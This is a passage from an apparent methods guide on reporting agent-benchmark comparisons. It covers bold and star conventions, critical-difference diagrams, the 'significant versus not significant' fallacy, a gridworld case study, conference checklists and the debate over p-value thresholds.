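> We ran both agents 20 times in each of ten environments and compared their average scores in each environment. B scored 5.3 points higher than A on average (95% interval 2.9 to 7.7). A two-sided paired t-test gave t(9) = 4.93, p = 0.0008, or 0.0016 after Holm's correction for two planned comparisons.

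> On the same ten pairs of averages, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the differences B − A gave W+ = 54 and W− = 1, with p = 0.004, or 0.008 after Holm's correction for two planned comparisons. No differences were tied or zero. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate of the difference was 5.5 points (95% interval 3 to 8).

A paper normally includes only one sentence from each pair, the one for the test the team planned. A single statement about software and exclusions can cover all the tests.

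### What bold type can mean

Most papers that compare agents put the main result in a table with some numbers in bold. Bold type may mark the highest average, an agent significantly better than all the others, any significant difference from a baseline, or a p-value below 0.05. The table below shows the running example's averages under three conventions.

| What bold marks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
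| The highest average | 53.3 | **58.6** | 54.8 |
| A significant difference from A (signed-rank test, two-sided, Holm's correction) | 53.3 | **58.6** | 54.8 |
| A significantly higher score than A (signed-rank test, one-sided, no correction) | 53.3 | **58.6** | **54.8** |

Without a caption, the first two rows look the same, although the first involves no test. B would be bold in the first row even if it led by only a tenth of a point after three runs. The third row differs only because a one-sided test without a correction gives p = 0.042 for C.

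Another common convention bolds the best agent and every agent that is not significantly different from it. The third row would also look the same under this convention, but C would be bold because it is not significantly different from B (p ≈ 0.7), not because it beat A. If bold marked only an agent that was significantly better than both others, the table would contain no bold.

The bold 54.8 in the third row is also misleading because it is an average, and the signed-rank test doesn't compare averages. A one-sided paired t-test does compare averages, and it gives p = 0.34 for C. The test used to decide what goes in bold should match the quantity in the table.

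Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compare how well language-model agents reproduce the results of human experiments. The caption of their leaderboard clearly explains that the highest values are coloured teal and the lowest salmon. The colours are not based on a significance test. The leader's main score is 0.589 and the next highest of the 40 combinations of model and agent design is 0.542, so readers need the standard errors in the appendix to judge the gap.

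*Naive Automated Machine Learning* (2021), which compares programs that choose machine-learning methods automatically, uses a more elaborate system. Bold marks the lowest error rate within each software library. Underlining marks results that don't differ significantly from the best in a signed-rank test, or that differ from it by less than 0.01. Other symbols mark results substantially better or worse than those of the paper's own method. The system is clear, but an underlined result may be either practically as good as the best or much worse but too variable for the test to detect the difference.

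### Rules for a readable table

Five rules prevent most misunderstandings.

- Bold has one meaning throughout a table, and the caption states it.
- If bold depends on a test, the caption names the test, the significance level, any correction, the direction and the reference agent.
- If bold marks the best agent, it also marks every agent that the test does not separate from the best.
- Results significantly worse than the reference get a different mark, such as italics.
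- A p-value or interval accompanies every comparison, whether or not the result is significant.

This version of the running example follows them, with A as the reference agent.

| Agent | Average score | Lead over A (95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3 | | |
| B | **58.6** | 5.3 (2.9 to 7.7) | 0.0016 |
| C | 54.8 | 1.5 (−6.6 to 9.6) | 0.69 |

> The table shows average scores from 0 to 100 in ten environments, with 20 runs per agent in each. Bold marks an average significantly higher than A's, and italics mark one significantly lower (two-sided paired t-tests across environments, 5% level, Holm's correction for two comparisons). The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

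The third rule stops a table from presenting a narrow, uncertain lead as a clear win, but it can also put an agent in bold because its scores are erratic. C trails B by 3.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from 12.5 points behind to 4.9 ahead, so C would share the bold type with B. A would not, although its average is only 1.5 points below C's, because its scores follow B's more closely. In a very small experiment, almost every agent could be bold.

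A fixed baseline avoids this problem and simplifies the correction. If the reference is instead whichever agent scored highest, the comparisons depend on the results, so the correction should cover all pairs of agents.

### Stars, diagrams and letters

Stars usually mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. They save space, but readers easily mistake them for a measure of the difference's size. The number of stars also depends on analytical details of little practical importance. B would get three stars from an uncorrected paired t-test, but two after Holm's correction or with the signed-rank test.

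A critical-difference diagram shows the results of a Friedman test and its post-hoc comparisons. Demšar introduced it as a compact alternative to a matrix of pairwise results. It places the agents on a line by mean rank, with the best on the right, and uses bars to join groups of agents that do not differ significantly. A separate bar shows the length of the critical difference. In the running example, a bar would join B and C, which have mean ranks of 1.7 and 1.5, and leave out A, which has a mean rank of 2.8.

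A second version of the diagram, for comparisons with a baseline, marks an interval of one critical difference on each side of the baseline's rank. Any agent whose rank falls outside this interval differs significantly from the baseline.

Critical-difference diagrams work well for comparing many agents, but they show only ranks, so they would hide C's collapse in environment 8. Because they rely on the Nemenyi test, their results also depend on which other agents are in the experiment. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on choosing and tuning algorithms, recommends both showing these diagrams and reporting the p-values.

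A letter display gives each agent one or more letters, and agents that share a letter do not differ significantly. After signed-rank tests on all three pairs with Holm's correction, A would have the letter a, B the letter b, and C both. The letters fit in a column beside the averages.

Overlapping groups are easy to misread in either format. In Demšar's comparison of four versions of a decision-tree program, the original was significantly worse than two of the tuned versions at the 10% level, but the fourth did not differ significantly from any of the others. The correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient to tell which group the fourth version belongs to. Demšar calls it nonsense to conclude that it belongs to both, because it cannot come from two different populations. Likewise, C's two letters don't mean that C is as good as both A and B, since A and B differ.

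### One significant result and one non-significant result

A table of comparisons with a baseline can lead readers to compare the other agents with each other. Direct tests of B against C show no significant difference (p ≈ 0.7 for the signed-rank test and p ≈ 0.35 for the paired t-test), but readers may conclude that B is better than C because B is significantly better than A (p = 0.004) and C is not (p = 0.084).

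A claim that agent B is better than agent C needs a test of the difference between B and C. Separate p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 are not enough, because they can come from nearly equal effects or from one agent having more variable scores. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made this point in their 2006 paper "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' Is Not Itself Statistically Significant."

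If a new agent is significantly better in a maze but not in a racing game, this doesn't mean its advantage is larger in the maze. To show that, the researcher would have to compare the two advantages directly, with an interval for the difference between them.

Counting significant wins across environments repeats the mistake many times. It also discards the evidence from non-significant wins, such as the 1,000 in Demšar's example. Demšar found that each year from 1999 to 2003, between 4% and 16% of the papers comparing algorithms at a leading machine-learning conference counted significant wins.

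The count of significant wins also depends heavily on the power of the tests. If a new agent is truly better in all 16 environments and each test has 30% power, we should expect about five significant wins. An agent reported as "better in 5 of 16" could therefore be better in all 16.

### A gridworld study with stars, arrows and bold type

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) studied agents learning to complete a task without causing side effects in four small grid worlds. In one, the agents delivered bottles that could break if dropped, and in another they could take a shortcut through doors but lost points for leaving one open. The paper compared a new method, SFELLA, which gives losses more weight than gains, with an existing method, TLO^A, which puts avoiding side effects first until that objective reaches a threshold.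 Each condition had 100 trials, and the main score was average performance over 5,000 episodes of learning.

To test robustness, Smith and colleagues multiplied the reward for avoiding side effects by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 in each world, which produced 16 settings. They write that SFELLA performed better than TLO^A in five of these and worse in two, but the marks in their table show six significantly better results and two significantly worse.

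The table uses stars for p-values, arrows for direction and bold for scores within 10% of the highest. Its notes explain all three and name TLO^A as the reference for the stars. The arrows are especially useful because a star alone could mark a significantly worse result. But the notes don't name the test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. The table makes 108 comparisons with TLO^A, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.0005. Readers can't apply this correction themselves because three stars mean only that p is below 0.001.

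Results with the same number of stars can also differ greatly in importance. In Sokoban, a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way, SFELLA gets three stars both for leading by 0.20 points in one setting and for trailing by 21 points in another.

The meaning of bold is clear, but it conflicts with the stars. In the standard version of the world with unbreakable bottles, all four methods qualify for bold because they score within 10% of the best, yet the stars mark three of them as significantly better than the fourth, TLO^A. A percentage rule also works poorly when the best score is near zero. In one setting of the world with doors, SFELLA's score of −0.58 is too low for bold, although the best score is −0.48, only 0.1 points higher. With the unbreakable bottles, TLO^A qualifies despite trailing by 1.67 points.

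The text gives a different impression from the table in places. According to the text, all methods except one performed about equally with unbreakable bottles, with no significant differences, but each of those methods has three stars in the table.

The count of significant wins makes SFELLA look more robust to changes in the side-effect reward than the scores do. Regardless of significance, SFELLA's average is higher in eight of the 16 settings, lower in seven and the same in one. Six of these differences are smaller than 0.1 points, so a count of all wins isn't a good summary either. The average lead is about 0.7 points.

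The 16 settings are not independent, because they are four versions of each of four worlds. Averaging within each world gives leads of 0.5, 2.2, −1.6 and 1.6 points. A paired t-test on these four values gives t(3) = 0.80, p ≈ 0.48 and a 95% interval from −2.0 to 3.4. The individual results are probably reliable, since each rests on 100 trials and some differences are large. But four worlds are too few to show that SFELLA generally copes better with rescaling of this kind. Smith and colleagues are suitably cautious, calling the support for that hypothesis "mixed" and later describing the results as contrary to it.

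Their third experiment, which compares SFELLA with another method at balancing resources, is a better example of reporting. They report t-tests with test statistics and confidence intervals. SFELLA collected significantly more food (t = 2.64, p < 0.01), but they explain that the difference was not substantial because SFELLA spent four more of the 5,000 steps collecting food.

### What conferences ask for

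AAAI, a major AI conference, asks authors in its *Reproducibility Checklist* whether they judge improvements using "appropriate statistical tests (e.g., Wilcoxon signed-rank)". It also asks for the number of runs behind each result, a measure of variation or confidence, the method for setting seeds, and the software versions.

Naming one test makes the example concrete, but authors with independent runs should not take it as a recommendation. The completed form in *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025) gives only "yes" as the answer, so readers still have to find out which test the authors used and on what observations.

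The checklist for NeurIPS, another leading conference, concentrates on error bars. According to the copy in *CivBench* (2026), authors should answer "yes" if at least the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. With ten observations, a standard deviation bar is about three times as long as a standard error bar.

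The checklist warns against symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, the simplest 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 76% to 99%. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models with small data sets, argues that intervals based on the normal approximation can be extremely misleading in such cases.

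*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives an unusually complete answer to the NeurIPS question. It names the seed as the source of variation and lists what each seed changes, including the data and the randomness in training. It also reports that, in simulations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds, the number available for the real data, and 93.3% with 200.

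A checklist does not guarantee that a paper reports uncertainty adequately. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), on benchmarks for agents, reports scores without error bars but notes that one of its measures captures variation between attempts, because an agent must succeed in every one of several attempts. That measure does penalise inconsistent agents, but it is still estimated from a limited number of tasks, so it needs an interval like any other score.

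IJCAI, a third conference, provides a checklist for 2026 but doesn't expect authors to submit it.

### How often papers report tests

Significance tests remain uncommon in evaluations of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used statistical testing. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks and found at least 205 without repeated experiments. Only 24.6% documented the hardware and 6.3% the operating system.

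According to *FlyAOC* (2026), the original papers on SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld also reported scores without formal intervals or tests. *FlyAOC* attributes this to the cost of running agents and notes that these papers emphasise large gaps rather than close rankings. Cost explains the lack of repeated runs but not the lack of intervals across tasks, which researchers can calculate from a single run of each task.

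*FlyAOC*, whose agents collect information about fruit-fly genes from research papers, calculates such intervals by resampling the genes. The intervals show how much the scores depend on which genes the benchmark includes. The paper notes that they don't cover variation between repeated runs, and it describes close results only as patterns in the scores.

*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use typed commands, reports no intervals or tests and says so. It advises readers to rely on large, stable gaps rather than small differences between neighbouring agents. This is much better than not mentioning the omission, but readers still have to guess how large a gap must be to be reliable.

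Confident wording is more common than significance tests. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers at major AI conferences claiming "state-of-the-art" performance in their abstracts is often above 30%. He also compared up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards. The share of pairs with a signed-rank p-value below 0.05 ranged from 7% to 75% across the leaderboards. Both leaderboards with only eight data sets had shares below 10%, and the highest share came from one with 57 subjects. The p-values apparently weren't corrected for multiple comparisons, so if anything the shares are probably too high.

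Oh also asked whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of tasks, led by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences, and kept its lead even without its best tasks, up to 20% of the total. Between 39% and 75% of pairs of models failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the leaderboard.

In the running example, B's lead over A easily meets all three conditions. B wins nine of ten environments, leads by 1.56 standard deviations, and would still lead without its eight best results. C also wins nine environments, but it fails the other two conditions because its lead is only 0.13 standard deviations and disappears without its two best results.

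A better average that fails Oh's scheme isn't necessarily due to chance, because a small improvement can be real and missing any one of the three conditions counts as a failure. His practical advice doesn't depend on the exact limits or require new experiments. He suggests reporting a win rate and an effect size, and using phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the evidence supports.

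### The dispute over thresholds

Hurlbert and Lombardi's objection to fixed significance levels applies particularly to tables, where a 0.05 threshold would put p = 0.049 in bold and p = 0.051 in plain type. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* recommends publishing exact p-values and discussing the strength of the evidence separately. It warns that focusing on a fixed level creates bad incentives for experiments and publication.

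*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) says that statisticians increasingly favour reporting p-values without thresholds. Thresholds are easy to misinterpret. The paper says that with a cut-off of 0.05, one in 20 significant differences will be false, but 5% is the false positive rate among comparisons of equally good agents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new agents are better than a baseline and the tests have 80% power. On average, the tests will correctly detect 80 of the better agents and produce 45 false positives among the other 900, so 36% of the significant results will be false.

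The main argument for thresholds is that people often have to make a decision, and a rule set in advance prevents them from changing the standard after seeing the scores. Without one, a team could call p = 0.08 promising when its own agent is ahead and negligible when a rival is ahead. The Dagstuhl report lists "nearly significant" as a faulty description of results for a similar reason. Holm's method and power calculations also need a significance level.

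These are good reasons to set a significance level for a planned decision, but they don't justify omitting the p-value. A table can always give exact p-values and intervals, and use bold for significance only when the plan specified a level. Plain type is better for exploratory comparisons, where the team is still looking for differences worth testing.
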